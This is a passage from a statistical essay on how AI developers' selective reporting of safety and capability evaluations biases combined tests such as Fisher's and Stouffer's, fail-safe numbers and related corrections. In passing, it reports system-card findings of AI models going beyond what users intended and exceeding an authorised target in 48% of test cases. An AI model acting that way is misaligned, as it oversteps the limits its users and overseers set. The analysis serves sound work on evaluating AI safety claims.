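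Brilhante and colleagues assume that hardly anyone goes beyond two attempts, because repeating an experiment takes time and money. This argument is weaker for automated evaluations, since rerunning one often takes little of either. Developers have also submitted the best of many attempts to AI leaderboards, which suggests that two is not a natural limit. But the Beta(1, m) distribution assumes independent attempts. Reruns on the same prompts share much of their random variation, so reporting the best of five may lower the p-value less than reporting the best of five fresh samples would.

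The distribution of a published p-value also depends on the researcher's stopping rule. In the scenario that Brilhante and colleagues find most realistic, a researcher gets a non-significant result, tries once more, and publishes the second result if it is significant and nothing otherwise. They treat the published p-value as Beta(1, 2), but under that rule it is uniform between 0 and 0.05, as with the strict cutoff, which is far more damaging. Beta(1, 2) is exact if the researcher always runs the experiment twice and reports the smaller p-value. It is also very nearly right if the researcher reruns only after a non-significant result but always publishes one of the two results.

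The distribution of the combined statistic has no convenient formula when some p-values are fake and some genuine. Santos, Brilhante and Mendonça (2024), in *Tables with Critical Values for the Meta-Analysis of Genuine and Fake p-Values*, estimated the thresholds by simulation, using 50 batches of 4,999 samples for each combination. Their tables cover sets of 3 to 26 p-values, with up to roughly a third fake. For ten p-values, the 5% thresholds are as follows.

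| Fake p-values among the ten | Fisher's threshold | Stouffer's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31.41 | 1.645 |
| 1 | 32.50 | 1.80 |
| 2 | 33.62 | 1.95 |
| 3 | 34.74 | 2.10 |

An analyst who used the ordinary thresholds when three of the ten p-values were fake would have a false positive rate of about 11% with Fisher's test and 12% with Stouffer's. To use the right row, the analyst has to know how many p-values are fake, which Santos and colleagues say is generally impossible. They suggest checking whether the conclusion holds for several plausible numbers.

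When three of five p-values are fake, they put Fisher's threshold at 21.82. The running example's statistic is 46.05, which an extra attempt at three of the five evaluations could not plausibly explain. Publishing only results with p ≤ 0.01 would easily explain it.

### Why the tests fail in different places

Neither test is more robust in general. Fisher's test was worse when the developer favoured significant results, and Stouffer's was worse when the developer reported the better of two attempts. This is because the tests score p-values differently. Fisher's test uses −ln p (the usual factor of 2 makes no difference here), and Stouffer's uses the z-score. These scores both have a standard deviation of 1 under the null hypothesis, so they can be compared directly.

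Fisher's test is more sensitive to additional small p-values, while Stouffer's is more sensitive to missing large ones. Replacing a p-value of 0.04 with one of 0.004 raises Fisher's score by 2.3 and Stouffer's by 0.9. Replacing a p-value of 0.9 with one of 0.6 raises Fisher's score by 0.4 and Stouffer's by 1.0.

A rule that favours significant results mainly adds small p-values. Each result selected for significance raises Fisher's score by 3.0 on average and Stouffer's by 2.1. Reporting the better of two attempts mainly removes large p-values, and those close to 1 almost never get reported. This raises the average score by 0.50 for Fisher's test and by 0.56 for Stouffer's.

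The thresholds add to this second difference. Over ten results, selection raises Fisher's total score by 1.58 standard deviations and Stouffer's by 1.78. Fisher's statistic has a long right tail, so its threshold is 1.80 standard deviations above the mean, and the typical selected set falls just short of it. The typical selected set passes Stouffer's threshold, which is only 1.645 standard deviations above the mean.

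A comparison by Loughin, cited in the review *Two P or Not Two P* (2024), found Fisher's test more powerful when evidence is concentrated in a few results and Stouffer's more powerful when it is spread over many. Selective reporting can produce either pattern without a real effect. A few filtered results among ordinary ones look like concentrated evidence, and ten slightly improved results look like evidence spread thinly. Fisher's test is most vulnerable to false positives from the first kind of selection, and Stouffer's to those from the second.

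A looser cutoff can hurt Stouffer's test more than Fisher's. Suppose a developer publishes a comparison whenever the new model did better than the old one, significant or not, so that the cutoff is 0.5 instead of 0.05. With ten published results, the false positive rate is 62% for Fisher's test and 94% for Stouffer's. This rule removes every negative z-score, all of which would have lowered Stouffer's sum. It affects Fisher's test less because a p-value above 0.5 adds at most 1.39 to Fisher's statistic.

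### More published results make the error worse

Adding more data increases the error here because the bias grows in proportion to √k, just as it does when every p-value is slightly too small. The false positive rate therefore approaches 100% as k increases, for any selection function that raises the average score.

The table gives the false positive rates of Fisher's and Stouffer's tests, in that order, for different numbers of published results. The second column gives the average number of evaluations a developer would have to run to get ten published results if the global null were true.

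| Reporting rule | Evaluations run per ten published | 1 result | 5 results | 10 results | 20 results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All significant results, half of the others (η = 2) | 19 | 10% / 10% | 11% / 9% | 13% / 11% | 17% / 13% |
| All significant results, a tenth of the others (η = 10) | 69 | 34% / 34% | 53% / 44% | 74% / 62% | 92% / 83% |
| The better of two attempts | 20 | 10% / 10% | 23% / 32% | 39% / 56% | 65% / 86% |
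| Only results that favour the new model | 20 | 10% / 10% | 33% / 56% | 62% / 94% | 92% / over 99% |
| Only significant results | 200 | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |

With η = 2, the false positive rates dip slightly when a second published result is added, to 9% for Fisher's test and 8% for Stouffer's, and then climb slowly. Stouffer's test would reach a rate of 50% at about 280 published results, compared with about seven when η = 10.

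The number of unreported results is a poor guide to how much selective reporting raises the false positive rate. Under three of the rules in the table, about half of all results go unreported, yet for ten published results the false positive rate of Stouffer's test is 11% under one rule, 56% under another and 94% under the third. If a developer disclosed how many evaluations it had run, but not how it chose which to report, readers could not tell these cases apart.

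With enough results, even a lenient reporting cutoff makes rejection certain. Any five p-values of 0.15 or less are jointly significant by Fisher's test, and any five of 0.23 or less by Stouffer's. For twenty results, the limits are about 0.24 and 0.35. As the number of results grows, the limits approach 1/e, or about 0.37, for Fisher's test and 0.5 for Stouffer's. Brilhante and colleagues derive the same value of 1/e for the geometric mean of a large number of null p-values reported without selection. A developer that published twenty results after quietly dropping everything above 0.35 would get a significant result from Stouffer's test every time, even if none of the twenty was significant by itself.

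## Claims of capability, harm and safety: which results are withheld

Every reporting rule considered so far has favoured small p-values. This suits a developer who wants to show that a new model is safer, if the null hypothesis is "the new model is no safer than the old one". But if the null hypothesis is "the new model is no more harmful than the old one", a small p-value is evidence of greater harm, and the same developer would rather withhold it.

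The formula for F(t), the probability that a reported null p-value is at most t, shows what difference this makes. It can be rearranged as

F(t) = t × (average of s(p) for p below t) / (average of s(p) for all p).

The fraction is above 1 when developers are more likely to report p-values below t than p-values in general, and a test at level t then rejects a true null hypothesis too often. The test stays valid if they are less likely to report p-values below t. Sood proves that, for commonly used p-values, F(t) remains an upper limit even when the null p-values are not exactly uniform.

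| Null hypothesis | What a rejection supports | What a developer might withhold | Error that becomes more common |
|---|---|---|---|
| The new model is no better than the old one | The new model is better | Large p-values | Claiming progress that did not happen |
| The new model is no more harmful than the old one | The new model is more harmful | Small p-values | Missing real harm |
| The harm rate is at or above a stated limit | The harm rate is below the limit | Large p-values | Calling an unsafe model safe |

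### Claims of progress

OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes the model as generally on par with GPT-5.2 Thinking on one set of safety tests, with statistically significant improvements on self-harm and non-violent illicit activity. Suppose a reader saw only those two improvements, each with a one-sided p-value of 0.05. Fisher's test would combine them into 0.017 and Stouffer's into 0.010, which would look like decent evidence of progress.

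OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) compares the same two models in nine categories, and GPT-5.4 Thinking scores higher in four, lower in four and the same in one. Nine independent tests of a model that was no safer would give two or more significant improvements about 7% of the time. Readers can check the other scores because OpenAI published them. If it had published only the two improvements, readers would have faced the false positive problem already described.

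### Claims that a model is no more harmful

Suppose that readers test for harm and the developer withholds every result with a p-value below 0.05. Under the null hypothesis, the reported p-values are uniform between 0.05 and 1, so a combined test rejects less often than it should. The test also becomes less likely to detect real harm.

Suppose a developer reports ten evaluations, and in each one the new model is truly worse by 0.8 standard errors. With 200 prompts per model, that is roughly a rise in harmful answers from 12% to 14.7%. A single evaluation detects a shift of this size only 20% of the time, so a developer that withholds the evaluations that detect it would need to run 12 or 13, on average, to have ten to report.

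Without selection, each z-score has a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 1. Removing z-scores above 1.645 lowers the mean to 0.45 and the standard deviation to 0.76. The average Stouffer's Z for ten results then falls from 2.53 to 1.43, below the 1.645 needed to reject the null hypothesis.

| What the developer reports | False positive rate, Stouffer | Power, Stouffer | False positive rate, Fisher | Power, Fisher |
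|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every result | 5% | 81% | 5% | 76% |
| Only results with p ≥ 0.05 | 1% | 40% | 0.2% | 16% |

Withholding two or three results halves the power of Stouffer's test and leaves Fisher's with almost none, because Fisher's depends more on the very small p-values that were withheld. Readers can trust a combined result that is still significant at least as much as usual, but they can learn little from one that isn't.

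With the same shift and the same rule, the power of Stouffer's test rises to 69% with 20 reported results and 94% with 40. But if the true shift is below about 0.14 standard errors, the reported z-scores average less than zero, and adding results makes the harm harder to detect.

The same withholding also makes the model look better than it is. A result with a p-value below 0.05 for harm has a p-value above 0.95 for improvement, so a test for improvement on the ten published results leaves out the worst ones. If the two models are equally safe, Stouffer's test will indicate an improvement about 8% of the time instead of 5%.

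There is evidence from other fields that unwelcome significant results go missing. *Evidence that nonsignificant results are sometimes preferred* (Chuard, Vrtílek and colleagues, 2019) examined behavioural ecology experiments that assigned animals to groups at random. Researchers often check that the groups did not differ beforehand, for example in body size, and a significant difference is embarrassing. Random assignment makes the null hypothesis true, so about 5% of these checks should be significant by chance. Only four of 250 articles (1.6%) reported a significant difference. Chuard and colleagues could not rule out that researchers had adjusted their data until the difference was no longer significant, but they consider selective reporting the simpler explanation.

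If each article counts as a single test, these figures imply that significant differences were about a third as likely as non-significant ones to be reported. Four articles is a small number, so this estimate is rough. If a developer reported alarming results at that rate, instead of never, Stouffer's test would have a power of about 58% in the example above.

Medicine is a closer parallel in subject matter, since the missing results there concern harm to patients. *Why clinical trial outcomes fail to translate into benefits for patients* cites a review of 11 studies that compared published and unpublished documents. The review found that someone relying on journal articles alone would have missed between 43% and 100% of adverse events, with a median of 64%. Some of these omissions may reflect journals' limited space rather than a preference for favorable results.

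### Non-significant results and near-misses

Even with full reporting, a failure to find harm is weak evidence of safety. At the 20% power in the example, four out of five evaluations of a model that was more harmful would show no significant harm. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), a study of models that make automated decisions, rejects a common version of this inference, that a confidence interval containing zero proves two methods are alike.

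Developers offer statements that they found no effect as reassurance. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) quotes Meta's statement on Llama 3.1 that it had "not detected a meaningful uplift" in what malicious users could do. Without knowing the size of the test and the smallest uplift it could have detected, a reader can't tell whether the model is safe or the test was too small to detect one.

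The comparison between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 Thinking raises a similar problem. GPT-5.5 scored lower in six of the nine categories, but OpenAI describes the two models as on par because most of the regressions are not statistically significant. It also found that the drop in one category, hate, came from translation requests that do not violate its policies. Six or more drops out of nine would happen 25% of the time by chance, so the number of drops alone is not alarming. The sizes of the drops might be alarming, but readers can't test them because OpenAI doesn't give the number of prompts beside the scores. On extremism, the score fell from 1.000 to 0.925. That would be three failures against none with 40 prompts per model (one-sided p = 0.12), or 15 against none with 200 (p ≈ 0.00002).

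Small signs of harm can add up in a combined test, just as small improvements can. Suppose that in each of ten evaluations the old model gives 24 harmful answers out of 200 and the new one gives 30. Each p-value is 0.19, so a developer could truthfully write "no significant regression" ten times. Stouffer's test gives a combined p-value of 0.003, and Fisher's gives 0.03. Combined tests are most useful to an outside reader in cases like this, because a developer that withholds only significant harm will still publish the results that fall short of significance. But the reader needs the ten p-values, or the counts behind them, to run the tests.

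### Claims that harm is below a limit

To support a claim of safety, a test needs a null hypothesis under which the model is unsafe. In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi use the null hypothesis that the model's true success rate at a dangerous task is at or above some limit. The test rejects this hypothesis only if the model fails enough times.

Suppose the limit on a model's success rate is 1%. A model with a true rate of exactly 1% has a probability of 0.99ⁿ of never succeeding in n independent trials, and this is the p-value when no successes are observed. It is 0.37 after 100 trials and falls below 0.05 only at 299, so 100 trials without a success are weak evidence that the rate is below 1%. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their tests to published evaluations and found that several widely cited negative findings were underpowered for the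 limits implied by the accompanying policy claims.

A limit can also be relative to an older model. A non-inferiority test asks whether the new model is worse by less than a margin Δ, the largest difference that does not matter in practice. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) gives the standard form, in which the null hypothesis is that the candidate is unacceptably worse than the reference. For harmful answers, let d be the new model's rate minus the old one's. The null hypothesis is d ≥ Δ, and the z-score is

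z = (Δ − observed d) / (standard error of d).

Suppose the old and new models each give 24 harmful answers to 200 prompts, and the test is meant to show that the new model is no more than 3 percentage points worse. The standard error of the difference is 3.25 points, so z is 0.92 and the p-value is 0.18. Identical scores are therefore not enough to show this at this sample size. With 1,000 prompts each and the same rates, the p-value would be 0.02.

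The margin has to be fixed before anyone sees the data. Otherwise, a developer with the 200-prompt result above could pass by choosing a margin of 5.5 points. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) tests whether compressed coding models are worse than larger files of the same models. With a 3-point margin, the adjusted p-values at three model sizes were 0.051, below 0.001 and 0.051, so two were just above the conventional 0.05 threshold. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* uses a 2-point margin and recommends a smaller one where wrong actions have serious consequences, which would apply to many safety evaluations.

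Selective reporting is most dangerous for claims of safety. If a model's true harm rate is exactly 1% and its developer runs 20 evaluations of 299 prompts each, about one will find no harmful responses. If the developer publishes only that one, readers will see a statistically significant result in favour of safety. The false positive rates are the same as for any other reporting rule that favours small p-values, but here a false positive means that people rely on a model that is too dangerous.

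A safety claim usually requires the harm rate to be below the limit on every evaluation, so the relevant p-value is the largest individual one, not the combined p-value from Fisher's or Stouffer's test. But the largest reported p-value covers only the evaluations the developer published, and one withheld failure is enough to make the claim wrong.

Publishing every result would still leave some doubt. OpenAI describes its capability evaluations of GPT-5.4 Thinking as a lower bound, because better prompting or further training could bring out more capability. A low success rate therefore applies only to the methods that testers tried. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) argues that confidence that a model cannot do harm should fall as its results approach the danger threshold.

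### When alarming results are good publicity

All of this assumes that developers would rather not publish alarming results, but some critics believe the opposite. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that warnings about AI also advertise its power, whether or not the people giving them intend it. In an interview reported by VandeHei (2026), in *Europe's $2B AI upstart says OpenAI, Anthropic are lying about safety*, Uljan Sharka, who runs the AI company Domyn, accuses OpenAI and Anthropic of training the frightening behaviour into their models to prop up their valuations. Sharka sells a competing product, and the two companies insist that their fears are real and come from private testing.

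Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replies that researchers outside the companies are just as worried, and that the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies to promote. This is a good argument that the warnings are sincere, but it doesn't show which results get published, because even a sincere developer might prefer to publish frightening results over dull ones.

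If developers do favour alarming results, tests for harm have the same problem as tests for progress, and readers will too often conclude that a new model is more harmful. A developer could also favour striking results, whether good or bad. Suppose it published only results with a p-value for harm below 0.05 or above 0.95. With ten published results and two equally safe models, Stouffer's test would wrongly find harm about 21% of the time and Fisher's about 73%, because in Fisher's test the good results do little to offset the bad ones.

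Developers do publish some unwelcome findings. OpenAI estimated from internal coding sessions that GPT-5.5 was slightly more misaligned than GPT-5.4 Thinking, though nearly all of the misbehaviour was of low severity. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the company held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which its head of safety systems said "didn't quite meet the bar". These cases show that developers don't hide every bad result, but not how many others went unreported. Such disclosures may also lack a p-value. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Andrea Baronchelli, a professor of complexity science, notes that OpenAI had not released enough information to tell how likely the model was to cause harm.

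Anyone combining the p-values therefore has to argue for the likely direction of selection in each evaluation. The key findings in OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 include a large step up in cybersecurity capability and a greater tendency than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended. The cybersecurity finding is alarming but could also attract customers, so a developer could have reasons to publish it or to play it down. The finding about exceeding the user's intent is unlikely to attract them, and the main reason to publish it is candour.

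The incentive to withhold a result can also change over time. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it reported that in a new evaluation without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol had gone beyond its authorised target in 48% of cases and Astra in none. Sol's result would have been bad news at its own launch, but at Astra's launch it made the improvement look larger.

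## How many unreported results a combined finding can withstand

Readers who cannot see the unreported evaluations can still estimate how many it would take to overturn a combined result. If it would take thousands, the developer probably did not run them, but a result that three could overturn is fragile. The psychologist Robert Rosenthal published a formula for this number in 1979, in *The “file drawer problem” and tolerance for null results*. The formula is still popular. Fragkos, Tsagris and Frangos (2014), in *Publication Bias in Meta-Analysis*, cite two reviews of how researchers check for publication bias, which found that 22% of psychology meta-analyses and 30% of those in ecology used it.

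### The fail-safe number

Rosenthal started from Stouffer's test. Let S be the sum of the k published z-scores, and suppose that the drawer holds n more results whose z-scores average zero. Adding them leaves the sum at S, but Stouffer's divisor grows from √k to √(k + n). The combined result stops being significant when S/√(k + n) drops to 1.645, which happens at

n = S²/2.706 − k,

where 2.706 is the square of 1.645. This n is the fail-safe number.

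In the running example, each of the five p-values of 0.01 has a z-score of 2.326, so their sum S is 11.63 and S² is 135.3. Dividing by 2.706 gives 50, and subtracting the five published results leaves 45 unreported results. Rosenthal suggested treating a finding as robust to unreported results if this number is above 5k + 10, which is 35 here, so the five published evaluations would pass.

The fail-safe number is often very large. In 1978 Rosenthal and the statistician Donald Rubin combined 345 studies of whether one person's expectations change how another behaves, and calculated a fail-safe number of 65,122. They thought it unlikely that so many unpublished studies of the subject existed.

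### What a file drawer contains

The statistician Janet Elashoff objected in the same journal issue. According to *A brief history of the Fail Safe Number in Applied Research* (Heene, 2010), she pointed out that if the hidden studies could have negative effects, 345 of them would be enough to bring the average effect to zero. Each would only need an effect equal and opposite to that of a published study.

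Unpublished z-scores are likely to average below zero because the highest scores were published. If there is no real effect, all the z-scores average zero. When the top 5% are published, with an average of 2.06, the other 95% must average −(0.05 × 2.06)/0.95, or about −0.11. Rosenthal's formula assumes that unpublished scores average zero, which would be right only if there were no publication bias.

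This objection took a decade to be published in full. *A Generalized Publication Bias Model* (Schonemann and Scargle, 2008) describes two earlier manuscripts that made it, by Darlington in 1980 and Thomas in 1985. *Psychological Bulletin* rejected both. Darlington imagined that the 345 studies were the 5% that came out significant by chance in a field with no real effects. There would then have been 345 × 20 = 6,900 studies, not the 65,467 that Rosenthal and Rubin's calculation requires. The example shows the fault in the method, but it does not show that their finding was spurious. Their fail-safe number implies an average published z-score of about 1.2, so many of the 345 studies were not significant. Darlington's assumption that only significant studies were published therefore cannot be literally true.

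Iyengar and Greenhouse (1988), in *Selection Models and the File Drawer Problem*, finally published a correction. They assume that nothing in the drawer is significant, so each hidden z-score comes from a normal distribution cut off at 1.645, with a mean of −0.11. The published finding then stays significant as long as

(S − 0.11n)/√(k + n) ≥ 1.645.

For the running example, this holds up to n = 24 and fails at 25. A shift of a tenth of a standard error per hidden result therefore removes almost half of the original tolerance of 45. The drop was larger when Albertine (2016), in *Some Methods for Addressing Publication Bias in Statistical Meta-analysis*, applied both formulas to six studies of programmes that pay poor families to keep their children in school. The fail-safe number fell from 1,331 to 292. Most of the first figure comes from one study with a z-score of 37, without which Rosenthal's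 formula gives about 190.

The corrected formula still assumes that the new model and the old one are equally safe. If the new model were really worse by one standard error on each hidden evaluation, the combined finding in the running example could withstand only six of them.

### Why the number grows so fast

Scargle tested both formulas on the imaginary field of 1,000 null studies described earlier, in which the 50 significant studies are published and the other 950 are not, so the true ratio of unpublished to published studies is 19. Rosenthal's formula gives about 78, and Iyengar and Greenhouse's gives 11.4.

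Scargle counts both as errors, but the second is better described as the answer to a different question. Adding all 950 hidden studies to the analysis would bring the sum of the z-scores to zero, but significance disappears after about 570, and 570/50 is 11.4. This formula correctly shows whether the hidden studies could overturn the finding. A reader using Rosenthal's formula would conclude that almost 3,900 hidden studies were needed, decide that nobody could have run so many, and accept a result produced entirely by chance.

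Rosenthal's fail-safe number is unreliable here because it grows roughly with the square of k, the number of published studies, while the actual number of unreported studies grows in proportion to k. Under Scargle's rule, there are 19 unreported studies for every published one. With five published studies, Rosenthal's formula gives about 34, but 95 studies would be unreported. The fail-safe number exceeds the actual number once there are about 13 published studies, and the gap widens as k increases. A large fail-safe number may therefore mean only that many studies have been published.

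Rosenthal's limit also doesn't measure how many tests it would take to produce the published results by chance. Meta-Essentials' *Failsafe-N tests*, part of the manual for a set of meta-analysis workbooks, describes a method by Gleser and Olkin that comes closer to this. It assumes that the published p-values are the smallest of all those obtained, and estimates the total from the largest published one. In the running example, the fifth-smallest of N null p-values is on average 5/(N + 1), so a value of 0.01 suggests a total of about 499. The 45 hidden results at Rosenthal's limit, which bring the total to 50, are enough to dilute the finding but far too few to explain it, because 50 null evaluations would produce five or more p-values of 0.01 or less only about once in 7,000 tries.

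### What defenders say it measures

Use of fail-safe numbers grew roughly exponentially despite the criticism, and Heene found 520 meta-analyses published between 1979 and 2008 that used one. Heene also reviewed the most cited handbooks and concluded that none addressed the zero-average assumption. That seems a little harsh on Begg, whose 1994 chapter did call the assumption artificial. The other handbooks discussed different problems, such as the fact that the combined test rejects only the global null.

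Defenders of the fail-safe number now make modest claims for it. The documentation for *fsn*, a function in the popular statistics package metafor, warns that the function estimates only how many missing studies would be needed to overturn the findings, not how many are missing. *The file-drawer problem revisited* (Rosenberg, 2005) recommends fail-safe numbers as a quick way to judge whether publication bias is likely to be a problem, and gives a version that weights studies as an ordinary meta-analysis does.

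*Reverse-Bayes methods for evidence assessment and research synthesis* (2021) shows that the number can also be read as the strength of prior scepticism needed to make the result unconvincing. For the seven trials of corticosteroids in COVID-19 patients, Rosenberg's version of the number is 20. A sceptic would therefore need a prior belief in no effect as firm as if 20 average-sized trials had already found none. Under this interpretation, the number measures the strength of the published evidence and does not estimate how many results went unreported.

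That reading is defensible, but it makes the fail-safe number redundant. If Z is Stouffer's combined z-score, Rosenthal's formula becomes k(Z²/2.706 − 1), so anyone who knows k and Z can calculate it. Scargle similarly argues that there are more direct ways to assess significance.

### A guarantee from the total alone

All the versions so far need an assumption about what the hidden results look like. A reader using Fisher's test doesn't need one if they know N, the total number of evaluations.

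Each p-value adds −2 ln p to Fisher's statistic. No p-value is above 1, so this term is never negative. Leaving a result out can therefore lower the sum or leave it unchanged, but cannot raise it:

sum over the k reported results ≤ sum over all N results.

To allow for hidden results, the reader compares the reported statistic with the 5% threshold for 2N degrees of freedom instead of 2k, which amounts to assuming that every hidden p-value was 1. If the N tests are independent, the full sum exceeds this threshold at most 5% of the time under the global null. The reported sum is never larger than the full sum, so the same limit applies to it.

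This argument holds for any selection function. Even if a developer looks at all N results and reports the most flattering subset, the false positive rate is at most 5%.

The running example has a Fisher statistic of 46.05.

| Total evaluations (N) | Hidden | 5% threshold | Largest possible combined p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 18.31 | 1.4 in a million |
| 10 | 5 | 31.41 | 0.0008 |
| 15 | 10 | 43.77 | 0.031 |
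| 16 | 11 | 46.19 | 0.051 |

The combined finding from the five published results therefore stays significant with up to ten unreported results, whatever they showed, but not with eleven. The bound also covers reruns if each attempt uses fresh prompts and counts towards N. If five evaluations each report the best of three attempts, N = 15 and the combined finding is still significant, but with four attempts each, N = 20 and it is not.

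A single unreported result can be enough to overturn a weaker finding. The p-values 0.04, 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30 have a Fisher statistic of 16.67 and are jointly significant if N is 4. If N is 5, the threshold rises to 18.31 and they are no longer jointly significant.

Meta-Essentials includes a fail-safe number based on Fisher's statistic, but it is of Rosenthal's type, because the manual assumes that the missing studies have effects of essentially zero. A null p-value adds 2 to Fisher's statistic on average. If every hidden result added exactly that much, the running example would withstand about 107 of them instead of ten.

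The number of hidden results that the Fisher bound guarantees a finding can withstand also grows more slowly than Rosenthal's fail-safe number. For fifty published p-values of 0.01, Rosenthal's number is about 4,950, whereas the Fisher bound allows 156 hidden results. Each reported p-value of 0.01 adds 9.2 to Fisher's statistic, while each evaluation, reported or hidden, raises the significance threshold by at least 2. So however many such p-values a developer publishes, the combined result is guaranteed to stay significant only if they make up at least 22% of all the results.

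### Why Stouffer's test gives no such guarantee

With Stouffer's test, one hidden result can cancel any number of published ones if it is extreme enough. In the running example, it would need an implausibly extreme z-score of about −7.6, but a few less extreme results would have the same effect. Three hidden p-values of 0.99 bring the combined result to the edge of significance, and a fourth raises the combined p-value to 0.22. From N alone, a reader can conclude only that the full Stouffer p-value is below 1.

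A modified test can avoid this by counting every negative z-score as zero. The sum over reported results then cannot exceed the sum over all results, which has a known distribution under the global null when the tests are independent. Under this test, the running example remains significant with up to about 13 hidden results. However, the modified test is no longer Stouffer's and needs its own table of thresholds.

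The drawback of Fisher's guarantee is that bad results hardly affect the test. If a developer hid four evaluations with p-values of 0.99, the Fisher bound for N = 9 would still be 0.0003. That would be good evidence that the model improved on at least one evaluation, but not that it was safer overall.

### Bonferroni and counting small p-values

The Bonferroni correction also needs only N, the number of tests. It multiplies the smallest reported p-value by N and rejects the global null if the product is at most 0.05. Under the global null, each of the N p-values has at most a 0.05/N probability of being at or below 0.05/N. These probabilities sum to at most 0.05, so the probability that at least one p-value is that small is also at most 0.05, whether or not the tests are independent. Hiding results cannot help the developer, because the smallest reported p-value is never smaller than the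 smallest of all N.

For the running example, 0.01 × 5 is exactly 0.05, so Bonferroni gives a significant result if N is 5 but not if N is 6. It uses only the smallest p-value, so it gains nothing from the other four also being small. With a single extreme result, however, Bonferroni tolerates more hidden results than the Fisher bound does. One published p-value of 0.0001 stays significant with up to 499 hidden results under Bonferroni, but only four under the Fisher bound. Bonferroni also identifies the evaluation that improved, which Fisher's test does not.

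Counting small p-values suits the running example much better than Fisher's or Stouffer's test. *The poolr Package for Combining Independent and Dependent p Values* (Viechtbauer and Cinar, 2022) lists a binomial test among the standard ways to pool p-values. The *Annotated Bibliography of Some Papers on Combining Significances or p-values* (2007) lists the closely related general form of Wilkinson's test, which uses the kth smallest of N p-values. The example's five reported p-values are all at or below 0.01, and hidden results can only add to that count. If there are 198 results in total, five or more p-values this small would occur by chance just under 5% of the time, so the combined finding can withstand 193 hidden results.

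However, the reader must decide to use the fifth-smallest p-value before seeing the results. A reader who uses the fifth because the developer published five is letting the developer choose the test. Multiplying the combined p-value by N, to allow for every rank the developer could have chosen, reduces the tolerance to 65 unreported results, which is still far more than ten. An evaluation of an equally safe model has only a 1% chance of adding to the count, so each hidden evaluation weakens the finding only slightly, whereas it raises Fisher's threshold by more than 2.

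| Method | What it assumes about hidden results | Hidden results the example survives |
|---|---|---|
| Rosenthal | Z-scores average zero | 45 |
| Iyengar and Greenhouse | None significant, z-scores average −0.11 | 24 |
| Fisher with known N | Independent tests | 10 |
| Fifth-smallest p-value, rank fixed in advance | Independent tests | 193 |
| Fifth-smallest p-value, corrected for choice of rank | Independent tests | 65 |
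| Bonferroni with known N | Nothing | 0 |

### What counts towards N

The last four methods are reliable only if the figure for N is accurate. N has to include every test that could have supplied a published result, including tests from abandoned runs and unreleased variants of the model. Scores from these runs and variants are unlikely to be independent. Developers may not disclose such a figure.

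N must also not depend on the results. Suppose a developer runs one evaluation, stops if it is significant, and otherwise runs a second and combines the two with Fisher's test. The developer hides nothing and reports N truthfully, but the false positive rate is 7.6%. A reader can avoid this by setting N to the largest number of evaluations the developer was prepared to run, here two, even if it ran fewer. An evaluation that was not run then counts as a p-value of 1, as a hidden one does, and the false positive rate is again at most 5%.

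## Correcting p-values when the reporting rule is known

A reader who knows how a developer chose which results to publish can correct the p-values without knowing how many results it left out. Suppose the developer publishes every result with a p-value of 0.05 or less and nothing else. If the null hypothesis is true, a published p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 0.05, however many evaluations the developer ran. The reader can therefore compare the published p-values with a uniform distribution from 0 to 0.05 instead of the usual one from 0 to 1.

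### Conditional p-values

A conditional p-value is the probability that a reported result would have a p-value at least as small as the observed one, if the null hypothesis were true. Sood, who calls it a selective p-value, calculates it as

p* = ∫₀ᵖ s(u) du / ∫₀¹ s(u) du,

where s is the selection function. This is F(t), the distribution of reported null p-values, evaluated at the p-value in hand. Any continuous variable becomes uniform when put through its own cumulative distribution, so p* is uniform under the null hypothesis, and Fisher's and Stouffer's tests can combine conditional p-values in the ordinary way.

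With a cutoff of 0.05, p* is p/0.05, or 20 times p. After this correction, a published result is significant at the 5% level only if its original p-value was 0.0025 or less. Sood recommends this as a rule of thumb for any literature that publishes only significant findings.

Other selection rules need different corrections. Fithian, Sun and Taylor (2014), in *Optimal Inference After Model Selection*, follow the principle that "the answer must be valid, given that the question was asked." In their example, an analyst tests an effect only if its estimate is more than one standard error from zero in either direction. The two-sided threshold for the z-score then rises from 1.96 to 2.41.

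In the running example, a cutoff of 0.05 turns each p-value of 0.01 into 0.20. Each result then adds 3.22 to Fisher's statistic, for a total of 16.09. This is below the threshold of 18.31, so the combined result is not significant (p = 0.097). For Stouffer's test, each z-score falls from 2.326 to 0.842, and the combined p-value is 0.030. The table gives the same calculation for other rules.

| What the developer reports | Each 0.01 becomes | Fisher | Stouffer |
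|---|---|---|---|
| Every result | 0.01 | 1.4 in a million | 1 in 10 million |
| All results with p ≤ 0.05, a tenth of the others | 0.069 | 0.003 | 0.0005 |
| Only results with p ≤ 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.097 | 0.030 |
| Only results with p ≤ 0.025 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| Only results with p ≤ 0.01 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At the 0.05 cutoff, the two tests disagree about whether the new model is safer on any of the five evaluations. Stouffer's test tends to give a smaller combined p-value than Fisher's when the individual p-values are identical and moderately small, as these five are. A reader who had chosen Fisher's test in advance would have to accept its combined p-value of 0.097.

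The correction reduces power but leaves enough to be useful. If five published evaluations each had 80% power before selection, Stouffer's test on the conditional p-values would detect the improvement about 91% of the time, or about 56% of the time if each had 50% power.

A reader can also use the 0.05 correction without knowing how often the developer reports non-significant results. The reader discards any published p-value above 0.05 and multiplies the rest by 20. Under the null hypothesis, the remaining p-values are uniform between 0 and 0.05 before multiplication, whatever share of its non-significant results the developer publishes. The correction only requires that every significant result has the same chance of publication. However, it gives a weaker finding than a correction that uses the reporting rate. A reader who knew that the developer published a tenth of its non-significant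 results could report a Fisher p-value of 0.003 instead of 0.097.

### Which p-values can be corrected

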